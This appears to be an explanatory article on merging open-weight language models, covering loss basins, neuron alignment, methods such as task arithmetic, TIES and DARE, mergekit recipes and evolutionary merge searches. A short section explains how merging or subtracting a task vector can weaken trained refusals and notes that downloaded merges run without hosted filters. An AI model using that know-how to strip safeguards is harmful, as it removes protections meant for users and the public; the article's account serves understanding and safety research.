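# Merging open-weight AI models: combined abilities, lost safeguards and control

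## What is model merging, and which models can be merged?

Model merging creates a new AI model by combining the internal numbers of two or more trained neural networks, often by simple averaging and usually without any further training. The person merging them needs to be able to read those numbers, so in practice merging happens among models that developers publish for download. Researchers merge models to save computing power, and hobbyists do it to build models to their own taste. Merging matters for AI safety because the person doing it chooses the original models and their proportions, and the result can have a mix of abilities and safeguards that no developer ever tested.

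In 2024 Meta released Llama 3 8B, a language model with about eight billion internal numbers. Saama AI Labs trained a copy of it further on biomedical data. On the model card, *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, the developers report an average score of 72.5% on nine biomedical tests, against 62.9% for Mistral 7B, a general model of similar size. Meta trained another copy to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A user who wants both the biomedical ability and the refusals can average each pair of corresponding numbers in the two models to make a third model of the same size. If one model has 0.12 and the other has 0.16 in the same position, the new model gets 0.14.

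In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the changes that specialist training makes to a model with the changes that safety training makes, and got specialist models that were safer and still useful. Merging models in a different way can instead weaken their refusals.

### Weights, open releases and lineages

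Training sets a model's internal numbers, called *weights*, which determine its behaviour. To produce an answer, the computer turns the user's text into numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplications and additions with the weights.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer may still keep the training data private and attach conditions to the model. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires anyone who redistributes the model to include an attribution notice and follow an acceptable-use policy.

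A *base model* is a released model from which people make variants, and a *fine-tune* is a variant made by training the base further on new data. For example, OpenBioLLM-8B is a fine-tune of the base model Llama 3 8B. A *merge* is a model whose weights are calculated from the weights of two or more *parents*, and the merge is their *child*. A model's *lineage* consists of the model, its ancestors and its descendants. In the example above, the third model's lineage runs back through both fine-tunes to Llama 3 8B, and it will grow forward if somebody uses the third model as a parent.

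Merging differs from ensembling, which means running several models side by side and pooling their answers. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that an ensemble combines predictions while the models run, whereas a merge combines the models beforehand and then needs no more computing resources to run than one parent. An ensemble of three eight-billion-weight models keeps 24 billion weights in memory and does three times the work of a merge of the same models, which has only eight billion weights.

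Distillation uses one model's answers to train another. It doesn't require access to the first model's weights, so it works on models that are available only through a website, and the two models can have different designs. It requires a training run and sometimes permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, forbids using the model's output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 itself and its derivatives. Fine-tuning also requires examples and computing power, because it changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the model's errors. A simple merge takes one pass of arithmetic over existing files.

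### Why an average of two networks can work at all

Neural networks are highly non-linear, so averaging the billions of numbers that define two good models could easily produce a useless one.

The usual explanation uses a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the *loss*, a number that measures how badly a network with those weights does on some set of data. Training moves the network downhill. A *loss basin* is a low region within which models can be averaged and still work. The average of two parent models lies halfway along the straight line between them, so the merge works if the ground along that line stays low.

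Researchers measure this with the loss barrier. For parents A and B with weights θ_A and θ_B, and a mixing proportion α between 0 and 1,

barrier = max over α of L((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss. If the parents have losses of 1.0 and 1.2 and the worst mixture between them has 1.25, the barrier is 0.15 and merging does little harm. If the worst mixture has a loss of 6, the barrier is 4.9 and the models in the middle are useless. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* when the barrier on the straight line is close to zero. The word "linear" matters, because researchers had already found that curved low paths connect most pairs of trained networks, and a curved path is no help to somebody who wants to take an average.

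Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the term and showed when the property appears. For each of several image-recognition networks, they trained two copies on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error rate, rather than the loss, of 30 mixtures along the line between the finished copies. When they split the copies at the very start of training, the mixtures in the middle did no better than random guessing in every network except the smallest. When they trained a network briefly before copying it, the error rate stayed flat along the line. The first 3% of training was enough for the small ResNet-20, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. The early part of training therefore determines which basin a network ends up in.

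Fine-tunes of one base model split much later than that, after the base model's training is complete. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuned copies of it on chest X-rays, clip art, sketches and other images. They found no barrier between two fine-tunes for the same task, but clear barriers between networks trained on that task from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tunes were also closer together. On the clip-art task, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch.

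Distance matters because of a standard result that Song and Zheng apply to merging. If K is the largest curvature that the loss surface has anywhere, then

L(average) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] ≤ (K/8) × (distance between A and B)².

The upper limit on the damage grows with the square of the distance. With the clip-art figures, and the same K in both cases, this limit is about 21 times as high for the networks trained from scratch. The formula explains why closeness helps, but it can't predict how good a particular merge will be, because the actual damage may be lower than the limit and K is hard to estimate for a model with billions of weights.

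Fine-tunes of one base usually share a basin, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), fine-tunes of one language model fell into a small set of basins instead of a single one, and those within a basin tended to generalise to unfamiliar text in the same way. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared fine-tunes for the same task, while people who merge models mostly want to combine different skills. Song and Zheng list it as an open question why the basin of a large language model should be broad enough to hold fine-tunes for quite unrelated tasks, though in practice it often is. They add that very different training settings, such as the size of the training steps, can push two fine-tunes of one base into separate parts of the basin and make the merge worse.

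### Why averaging separately trained models usually fails

Two networks of identical design, trained on similar data from different random starting weights, can work equally well, but averaging their weights typically produces a useless model. Much of the problem is that the networks may learn similar features in different units, so averaging combines weights that don't correspond.

Averaging two networks that give identical answers can produce one that doesn't work. For example, suppose a small network has two neurons in its middle layer. The first responds to input *a*, the second responds to input *b*, and the output is twice the first minus twice the second. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, changes the order of the numbers in the network's file but not its answer to any input. Averaging the original and swapped files makes each neuron respond half to *a* and half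 to *b*, and the output weights of 2 and −2 cancel to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

Real networks can be shuffled in far more ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings for ResNet-50, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Nothing steers two training runs from different random starts toward the same ordering. Fine-tunes of one base model avoid this mismatch because they inherit its ordering.

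The remedy is *neuron alignment*. Git Re-Basin keeps one model fixed and looks for the reordering of the other model's neurons that best matches it, comparing either how the neurons respond to the same data or the weights themselves. It then puts the second model's neurons in the new order, which does not change that model's answers, and averages the two models' weights. Finding the best match by comparing weights is computationally intractable because reordering one layer disturbs the match in the next, so the algorithm works through the layers repeatedly until the match stops improving, which takes seconds to a few minutes. This method removed the barrier between two separately trained ResNets on a standard set of small images, and lowered but did not remove it on the much larger ImageNet collection. The paper also constructs an artificial pair of networks, of a kind that ordinary training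 does not produce, that no reordering could connect. Alignment therefore works because of the solutions that ordinary training happens to find, and it is not mathematically guaranteed to succeed.

Merging more than two separately trained models raises another problem. The average of several unaligned networks may not lie in any basin, so it is a poor target for alignment. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) instead proposes merging models in pairs, aligning them before every merge, so that eight models become four, then two, then one.

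These results all came from image networks of modest size. Language models use a design called the transformer, which can be changed in more ways without affecting its answers. Besides reordering its neurons, one can rotate the coordinates in which its layers pass information to each other, or shuffle its attention heads (the parallel units that relate words to one another), and compensate elsewhere. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these changes to align separately trained transformers. Earlier methods transformed one model to fit the other, but theirs adjusts both at once, using gradient descent to reduce the loss of mixtures of the two. The barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, and larger but still small for models with billions.

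This result weakens the old rule that only related models can be merged, but does not yet overturn it in practice. Li and Shen's models had the same architecture. Their method also needs text and an optimisation run, which gives up some of the savings in data and computing that make merging attractive. And a small rise in average loss on Wikipedia text is weak evidence that a model has kept a specialised skill or a habit of refusing, which may depend on finer detail.

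Weights from different model families usually cannot be averaged at all. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma have different layer sizes and vocabularies, so a given weight in one usually has no counterpart in another. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats weight merging as limited to models fine-tuned from the same parent. It also describes a way around this limit, which hobbyists call "Frankenmerging". This method stacks whole layers from different models, but it takes far more trial and error. Outsiders cannot merge a model that a company offers only as an online service, because they don't have its weights. They can still fine-tune an open model on its answers, which is called distillation, and merging can then carry the abilities gained this way to other members of the open model's family.

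### Safeguards inside the weights and safeguards around them

Developers restrain their models in two quite different ways, and merging affects only one of them directly.

The first is training, in which a developer fine-tunes the model until it habitually declines harmful requests. This habit is stored in the model's weights, so arithmetic on the weights can weaken or strengthen it. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), fine-tuning had damaged the refusals of several models, and adding a "safety vector", a fixed set of changes to the weights, restored them with little or no loss of performance. Such damage can be accidental, because even harmless training data can erode refusals, as the background to the repair method *SafeMERGE* (2025) explains. Blending a safety-trained model with its own base, which lacks that training, also lowers its safety scores. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration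 Trade-off* (2025), mixtures of Gemma and Qwen models did worse on a test of toxic output as the share of the base increased, until they scored about the same as the base itself.

The second kind of safeguard surrounds a hosted service. When people use a model through a company's website, the company can screen questions and answers with separate programs, have staff look for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. These safeguards are not in the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without any filter unless they install one. A merge made from downloaded models therefore has only one safeguard at first, which is whatever refusals remain after the weights are combined.

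### From averaged snapshots to hobbyist merges

Model merging grew out of a method for improving a single model. In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues averaged snapshots from one training run and found that the average generalised better than the final snapshot. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues extended this to "model soups", averages of many fine-tunes of one image model. In 2023 Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which subtracts the base model's weights from a fine-tune's to get a difference that can be added, scaled or subtracted. Hobbyists using Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, soon blended variants for photorealism, anime and painting through simple web interfaces, and Akiba and colleagues recall that for some time the most popular versions were such merges. Language model users merged with an open-source toolkit called mergekit, and by early 2024 merges dominated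 the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Since 2025 researchers have turned to harder cases. Li and Shen, for example, aligned unrelated transformers. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models at a time, with overlapping and sometimes conflicting training, to see which formulas still help.

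## How are the weights of several models combined into one?

Most merging methods do arithmetic on matching weights, and they differ mainly in how they treat a weight that changed differently in each of the models being merged. Suppose a toy base model has four weights, (1.0, 0.5, −0.2, 0.0). Two people fine-tune it for different purposes, producing model A with weights (1.4, 0.5, −0.5, 0.1) and model B with weights (1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.0). Fine-tuning raised the first weight in both models, but it lowered the third weight in A and raised it in B. The table shows the result of each method explained below.

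| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Model A | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| A's change from the base | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| B's change from the base | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Averaging, half and half | 1.3 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.35 | 0.47 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Task arithmetic, scale 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
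| TIES, largest half of the changes | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| DARE, one random draw | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Last two weights copied from B, the rest from A | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Models store their weights in *tensors*, which are grids of numbers, and each layer usually has several. Merging software works through the parent models one tensor at a time. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this process for the developer Liquid AI's own merges.

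### Averaging

The simplest method takes a weighted average of the parents:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Nθ_N, with α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N = 1.

Here θ₁ to θ_N are the parents' weights and the α's are their shares. Equal shares of A and B give (1.3, 0.45, −0.1, 0.05). A's third weight is 0.3 below the base and B's is 0.5 above it, so the average is only 0.1 above the base and the merge loses most of what either parent learned there. Raising A's share to three quarters moves the third weight to −0.3, closer to A's value, but also reduces B's contribution to every other weight.

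A *greedy soup* leaves bad fine-tunes out of the average. Song and Zheng describe the procedure as starting from one model and adding each candidate only if the new average does better on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.

Another refinement gives every weight its own shares. Fisher merging estimates how sharply each parent's predictions react when a given weight moves, and uses this estimate, F, as the share:

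θ_merged = (F_A θ_A + F_B θ_B) / (F_A + F_B).

If A's predictions are three times as sensitive to the third weight as B's, the merged weight is (3 × (−0.5) + 0.3) / 4 = −0.3. Estimating these sensitivities requires examples like those each parent trained on, and Song and Zheng point out that someone merging downloaded models may not have them. A related method, RegMean, chooses the weights that best reproduce the outputs of each parent's layers, and needs statistics about the training data that take up as much space as the model.

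### SLERP

Averaging also tends to shrink the weights. A model's list of weights can be treated as an arrow whose length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Model A has length 1.57 and model B has length 1.30, but their average has length 1.38, less than the 1.44 halfway between them. The average lies on the straight line between the tips of the two arrows, which passes closer to the origin than an arc would. Song and Zheng warn that this shrinkage can degrade a merge when the parent models are far apart.

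Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows the arc instead:

θ_merged = [sin((1−α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B,

where Ω is the angle between the two arrows and α is B's share. In the example Ω is about 32 degrees. Halfway along the arc, both multipliers come to 0.52 instead of 0.5, and the merge has length 1.44. If the parents have equal lengths, the merge has exactly that length too.

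SLERP makes less difference when merging closely related models. At an angle of 5 degrees, it lengthens the halfway average by about 0.1%. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged the medical model Meditron-7B with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, once by averaging and once by SLERP, and the two merges scored within half a point of each other on each of six tests. SLERP can also merge only two models at a time, and the third weight in the example still ends at −0.10, as it does with averaging.

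### Task arithmetic

Averaging operates on the models' full weights, most of which come from the base. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the changes instead. Each fine-tune's change from the base is its *task vector*. In the example, A's task vector is (0.4, 0, −0.3, 0.1) and B's is (0.2, −0.1, 0.5, 0). The merge adds them to the base, multiplied by a scale λ:

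θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N).

At a scale of 1, the sum of the task vectors is (0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1), and the merge is (1.6, 0.4, 0.0, 0.1). The first weight is further from the base than in either parent, because fine-tuning moved it in the same direction in both. With two parents, a scale of 0.5 gives the plain average again. The scale sets how much of the combined fine-tuning the merge receives, and too high a value can push the weights out of the loss basin. Ilharco and colleagues chose the scale by testing on held-out data.

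Adding task vectors works best when they point in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that most pairs of task vectors for different image tasks were close to perpendicular. The largest exceptions were similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. If two task vectors are perpendicular, adding one does not move the model along the other, but their changes to individual weights can still cancel. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding both leaves the second weight unchanged.

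Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In principle, anybody who can isolate the task vector for a trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, can subtract it the same way.

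They also combined task vectors by analogy. To judge whether Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops were positive, they took the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, added the vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text. This raised one mid-sized language model's accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% to 93.0% without any labelled Yelp reviews. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%.

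### TIES

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) attributed the losses in earlier merges to two kinds of interference. Small, unimportant changes in some parents dilute a change that matters to another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. TIES stands for the method's steps, "trim, elect sign and merge".

Trimming keeps the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. If the method keeps the largest half, A's task vector becomes (0.4, 0, −0.3, 0) and B's becomes (0.2, 0, 0.5, 0). This removes A's small change to the fourth weight and B's small change to the second.

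The method then chooses one sign for each weight by adding up the trimmed changes and taking the sign of the total. Larger changes count for more, so if two models each raise a weight by 0.1 and a third lowers it by 0.3, the chosen sign is negative. For the first weight, both changes are positive, so the chosen sign is positive. For the third, the total is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so the chosen sign is also positive, which is the opposite of A's change.

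Finally, the method averages only the changes whose sign matches the elected one, ignoring zeros:

τ_merged = average of the trimmed changes that have the elected sign, and θ_merged = θ_base + λτ_merged.

For the first weight, this is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3. For the third weight, only B's 0.5 remains, so TIES keeps that change in full, whereas averaging nearly cancelled both parents' changes. At a scale of 1, the merged weights are (1.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.0). TIES has discarded A's change to the third weight, even if A needed it for some skill or for its refusals.

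The evidence for trimming comes from a test of eleven models, each fine-tuned for a different task. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector, the models performed about as well as with all of them. Sign conflicts remained after trimming even with two models, and became more frequent as the number of models rose to eleven. Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping 20% of the changes and using a scale of 1 when there is no data to test on. They chose these values using models in which training had adjusted only a small set of added numbers, then applied them unchanged to models whose weights had all been retrained.

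### DARE

Trimming assumes that small changes are the dispensable ones. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, showed that one can also drop changes at random, as long as the ones that remain become larger to make up for it. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

new change = 0 with probability p, and δ / (1 − p) otherwise,

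where δ is the original change. With p = 0.5, about half of the changes disappear and the rest double. Suppose the random draw keeps A's changes to the first and fourth weights and B's changes to the second and third. After doubling, these are 0.8 and 0.2 for A, and −0.2 and 1.0 for B. Adding them to the base at a scale of 0.5 gives (1.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1).

Another draw would give a different merge. The third weight moves by +0.2 if the draw keeps both changes, −0.3 if it keeps only A's, +0.5 if it keeps only B's, and 0 if it keeps neither. These four outcomes are equally likely, and their average is +0.1, the same change that plain averaging produces.

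Yu and colleagues explain why this works by generalising that calculation. Each unit in a network adds up many products of a weight and an input. Dropping a change with probability p, and otherwise dividing it by 1 − p, leaves its expected value the same, so the expected total doesn't change either. The proof covers only the average over all draws, and any single draw will differ from that average. For each product, the average squared error is p/(1 − p) times the square of the part that comes from the change, which is 9 times at p = 0.9 and 99 times at p = 0.99. These errors partly cancel when a unit adds up thousands of products, which would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that models with more weights tolerate higher drop rates. A model with 70 billion weights could lose up to 99% of its changes with little effect on its performance.

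Dropping changes reduces interference because the parents then rarely change the same weight. If two parents each keep a random 10% of their changes, only about 1% of the weights receive a change from both.

DARE depends on the changes being small. In the models that Yu and colleagues examined, ordinary fine-tuning mostly moved weights by less than 0.002. Continuing the original pretraining on new text could move them by about 0.03, and DARE then failed. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% of the changes made the models noticeably worse. Randomly dropping even 10% of the fine-tuned model's full weights, instead of its changes, ruined the model.

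People often combine DARE with TIES. The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes a version in which random dropping replaces the trimming step, while the sign vote and selective averaging are unchanged. Another variant, DELLA, also drops changes at random but takes their size into account.

### Model Stock

Model Stock is meant for several fine-tunes of one base that were trained for the same task. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, trained an image-recognition model 50 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training images. The finished models all lay almost exactly the same distance, about 13.1, from their common average, and that average recognised images better than any single model did. Averaging two of the models reduced the distance to 9.2. Model Stock tries to get nearer to the centre without training dozens of models,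 by pulling the average of a few back toward the base:

θ_merged = t × (average of the fine-tunes) + (1 − t) × θ_base, with t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ),

where N is the number of fine-tunes and θ, without a subscript, is the angle between their task vectors. For two fine-tunes, t = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ). The method calculates t separately for each layer, and needs no data to do so.

To derive the formula, suppose each task vector is the sum of a shared part, which leads from the base to the centre, and a private part that comes from chance. Jang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the private parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. If each task vector has length *l*, the squared length of the shared part is the dot product of two task vectors, *l*² cos θ. The squared length of their average is *l*²(1 + cos θ)/2. The average comes closest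 to the centre when it is multiplied by the ratio of the first squared length to the second, which is 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ).

With two of these models, Model Stock reached a distance of 7.6 from the centre. It scored almost the same as the plain average on ordinary images and better on unfamiliar ones.

The worked example breaks Model Stock's assumptions. A's and B's task vectors conflict so much on the third weight that cos θ is about −0.25, which makes t about −0.67. The formula would move the merge away from both parents, to about (0.80, 0.53, −0.27, −0.03). Even without a conflict, the merge keeps little of the fine-tuning when the models have different skills. Perpendicular task vectors have a cosine of 0, so t is 0 and the result is the base model. At a cosine of 0.1, t is 0.18 and the merge keeps less than a fifth of the average change. Since Ilharco and colleagues found that task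 vectors for different tasks are often nearly perpendicular, Model Stock is better suited to merging models fine-tuned for the same task than to combining different skills.

### Subspace methods

The methods so far treat each weight separately or apply one proportion to a whole layer. Subspace methods instead use patterns across many weights. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits a tensor of changes, which is a grid of numbers, into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. In many task vectors, a few strong patterns account for most of the change.

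*Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) compares two methods of this kind. Task Singular Vectors projects the task vectors into a space of relatively few patterns and merges them there, which reduces interference between tasks. Iso-C adds up the task vectors in each layer and splits the total into patterns. It keeps the patterns but evens out their strengths, so that a task with large changes doesn't overwhelm one with small changes. Both methods need only the weights of the parents and the base model.

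### Stacking layers and copying components

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and rearrange whole parts of the models. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers for every piece of text and passes on a list of the same length. Layers from different models therefore fit together mechanically if the models use lists of the same length. If the first two weights of the toy model form one layer and the last two form another, placing A's first layer before both of B's layers gives a model with six weights, (1.4, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.0).

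Stacking layers this way is called Frankenmerging, which Goddard and colleagues call the "passthrough" method. Hobbyists used it to build the popular model Goliath-120b, and the developers of SOLAR-10.7B used it as the first step in building theirs. A stacked model is larger than its parents and takes more compute to run, so it loses the usual advantage of a merge over an ensemble. A layer may also work badly on the output of its new neighbour, which is why the method involves trial and error.

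Copying a component from one model into another, unlike stacking extra layers, keeps the model the same size. If the last two toy weights form a component, taking it from B and everything else from A gives (1.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.0). Each component then behaves as it did in its parent, at least when it gets similar input, and no averaging cancels the changes inside it.

### Taking only the experts from one parent

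A *mixture-of-experts* model is a language model that passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, called *experts*. This design divides the weights into parts that a merge can treat separately. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) used this division to merge two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and V3-0324, which answers directly. Both are variants of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, of which only about 37 billion are active for any one piece of text.

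In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, a small component called a *router* sends each piece of text to 8 of 256 experts. There are also attention weights, and shared experts that process every piece of text. Klagges and colleagues' method chooses a set S of tensors to merge, a share λ for each parent and a threshold δ:

merged tensor = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ if the tensor is in S and W₁ and W₂ differ by more than δ, and W₁ otherwise.

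W₁ and W₂ are the matching tensors of the two parents. The method measures their difference as the square root of the average squared difference between their numbers. If A is the first parent in the toy example, its first two weights differ from B's by 0.16 on this measure and its last two by 0.57. With a threshold of 0.3, the last two weights merge and the first two stay as they are in A. Setting B's share to 1 then copies B's last two weights, which gives the same result as before, (1.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.0).

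To take only the experts from R1, Klagges and colleagues made V3-0324 the first parent, put only the 256 routed experts of each layer into S, and set R1's share to 1. The child, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, has R1's experts but V3-0324's routers, shared experts and attention weights. These routers were not trained with R1's experts, but the combination is plausible because both parents inherited the order of their experts from DeepSeek-V3, so expert 57 in R1 probably still does a similar job to expert 57 in V3-0324.

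Ordinary models can also be combined into a mixture of experts by using the parents as experts and adding a router. Goddard and colleagues describe setting up the router without training it, either at random or with example prompts for each expert so that it routes similar text to that expert. The resulting model keeps each parent's expert weights separate, but it needs more memory than any one parent.

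### What one merge takes

Most people who merge language models use mergekit, which comes from the American company Arcee. The user writes a short recipe file that names the parents, the method and its settings. A TIES merge with the settings of the worked example looks like this:

```yaml
merge_method: ties
base_model: path/to/base
models:
  - model: path/to/model-A
    parameters: {weight: 0.5, density: 0.5}
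  - model: path/to/model-B
    parameters: {weight: 0.5, density: 0.5}
dtype: bfloat16
```

"Density" is the share of each parent's changes that the merge keeps. The last line sets the number format, which uses two bytes per weight. Users can also give different layers different settings. Because the recipe is a small text file, others can share it, repeat the merge exactly, or swap in another parent.

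Merging takes little computation. Klagges and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for each weight, while averaging two parents takes two multiplications and an addition. Most of the work is reading and writing files. For a model with eight billion weights, the TIES recipe above reads 16 gigabytes for each of three models, the base and both parents, and writes another 16 gigabytes. Mergekit loads only the tensors it needs at each step and then discards them, so even a laptop without a graphics card can run the merge. Klagges and colleagues similarly processed the 91,991 tensors of their 671-billion-weight models one at a time.

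According to the project page for Arcee's *mergekit*, merges can run entirely on an ordinary processor, or on a graphics card with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. The memory needed depends on the method. In the experiments for *MeRoTune* (2026), the trimming step of TIES needed more memory than an 8-gigabyte card had, so the researchers ran the merges on the ordinary processor instead. People without suitable hardware can upload a recipe to a web page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which merges the models and publishes the result to their account.

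The standard methods need no training data, but Fisher merging and RegMean do, and choosing good settings by testing also takes data. Testing uses far more computing than merging, because each candidate has to answer the test questions. *DARTS* (2026) merged three fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B in more than 120 ways, including 42 settings of TIES and 60 of DARE, and kept the setting with the best overall benchmark score for each method. The best score from many attempts tends to be partly luck, so it usually overstates how well the merge does on new questions. Evolutionary searches automate this choice of settings.

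Running a merged model may also take much more hardware than making it. Klagges and colleagues needed servers with eight high-end graphics cards to test their merges. A merged model is an ordinary model file in the same format as its parents, so it can be used directly in another merge. The *mergekit* page on PyPI, where users download the program, lists a tool for merging in several stages, in which the output of one merge becomes a parent in the next.

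## How do evolutionary searches choose what to merge?

An *evolutionary search* tries many merges, keeps those that score best on a chosen measure, and varies them to make the next batch. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, described an influential version in a 2024 preprint, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Mergekit's developers later added this kind of search to their toolkit.

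### How the search works

The user chooses the parent models, a merging method, and a set of questions with known answers. The search then adjusts the settings in the recipe. Akiba and colleagues used DARE with TIES and gave each parent two settings, a weight that scales its changes from the base model and a density. With three parents, the search therefore adjusts only six numbers, although each parent has about seven billion weights.

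The computer starts with a batch of recipes, called a *population*. It builds the merge that each recipe describes, runs it on all the questions, and records the share of correct answers as the score. It then generates new recipes that resemble the best ones and repeats the process until it reaches a fixed number of trials. It outputs the merge with the highest score.

Algorithms differ in how they generate the next batch. Akiba and colleagues used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws recipes at random from a cloud of points around a central recipe. Suppose a recipe has two numbers, the weights of a Japanese model and a maths model, and the centre is (0.5, 0.5). In the first batch, (0.4, 0.6) scores 30%, (0.6, 0.6) scores 38%, (0.5, 0.3) scores 20% and (0.7, 0.5) scores 34%. The average of the best two recipes is (0.65, 0.55), so the algorithm centres the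 next cloud there. The real algorithm gives better recipes more influence on this average and also changes the cloud's size and shape. If raising the first number while lowering the second keeps producing good merges, the cloud stretches in that direction, and later batches contain more recipes of that kind.

Akiba and colleagues started every setting at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/6. Their population size was 4 + 3 ln *n*, rounded down, where *n* is the number of settings. Six settings give a population of nine, so their 1,000 trials amounted to about 111 rounds.

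### Searching over proportions and over routes

Akiba and colleagues searched two kinds of recipe. One sets the mixing proportions and produces a merge the same size as its parents. They also tried giving different groups of layers their own proportions, but this brought no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too few questions to score with.

The other kind leaves every weight as it is and changes the route that text takes through the parents' layers. For example, text might go from layer 5 of model A to layer 20 of model B. This automates Frankenmerging. With two parents of 32 layers each and a route of up to 60 steps, each step can use any of the 64 layers or none. That gives 65⁶⁰ possible routes, or about 10¹⁰⁹, which is far too many to try.

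Akiba and colleagues narrowed the problem by listing all the layers of both parents in order, three times over, and letting the search switch each entry on or off. If each parent had two layers and the list repeated twice, the entries would be A1, A2, B1, B2, A1, A2, B1, B2. Switching on the first, second, fourth and sixth would give the route A1, A2, B2, A2. The real list has 192 entries and 2¹⁹² possible routes, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. CMA-ES doesn't need to try them all because it uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose new ones. The search ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates.

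The search also adjusted multipliers that scale what one layer passes to the next, to help newly adjacent layers work together. In one evolved model, setting all the multipliers to 1 lowered performance by more than 20 percent. Akiba and colleagues warn that this scaling is not enough if a parent model has been fine-tuned for much longer.

The two searches can also run one after the other. The search over proportions produces a merge, which then becomes one of the parents in the search over routes.

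### The Japanese mathematics experiment

Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They used three parents, all fine-tunes of Mistral-7B: the Japanese model Shisa Gamma 7B and the English maths models WizardMath 7B and Abel 7B. The final test was the Japanese part of MGSM, which consists of 250 school maths problems translated from the English dataset GSM8K. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. To score merges during the search, they translated another 1,069 GSM8K problems that were not in the final test.

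| Model | Weights | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese (average of nine tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B (parent) | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B (parent) | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B (parent) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Search over proportions | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search over routes | 10 billion | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
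| TIES, standard settings | 7 billion | 4.4 | 63.7 |
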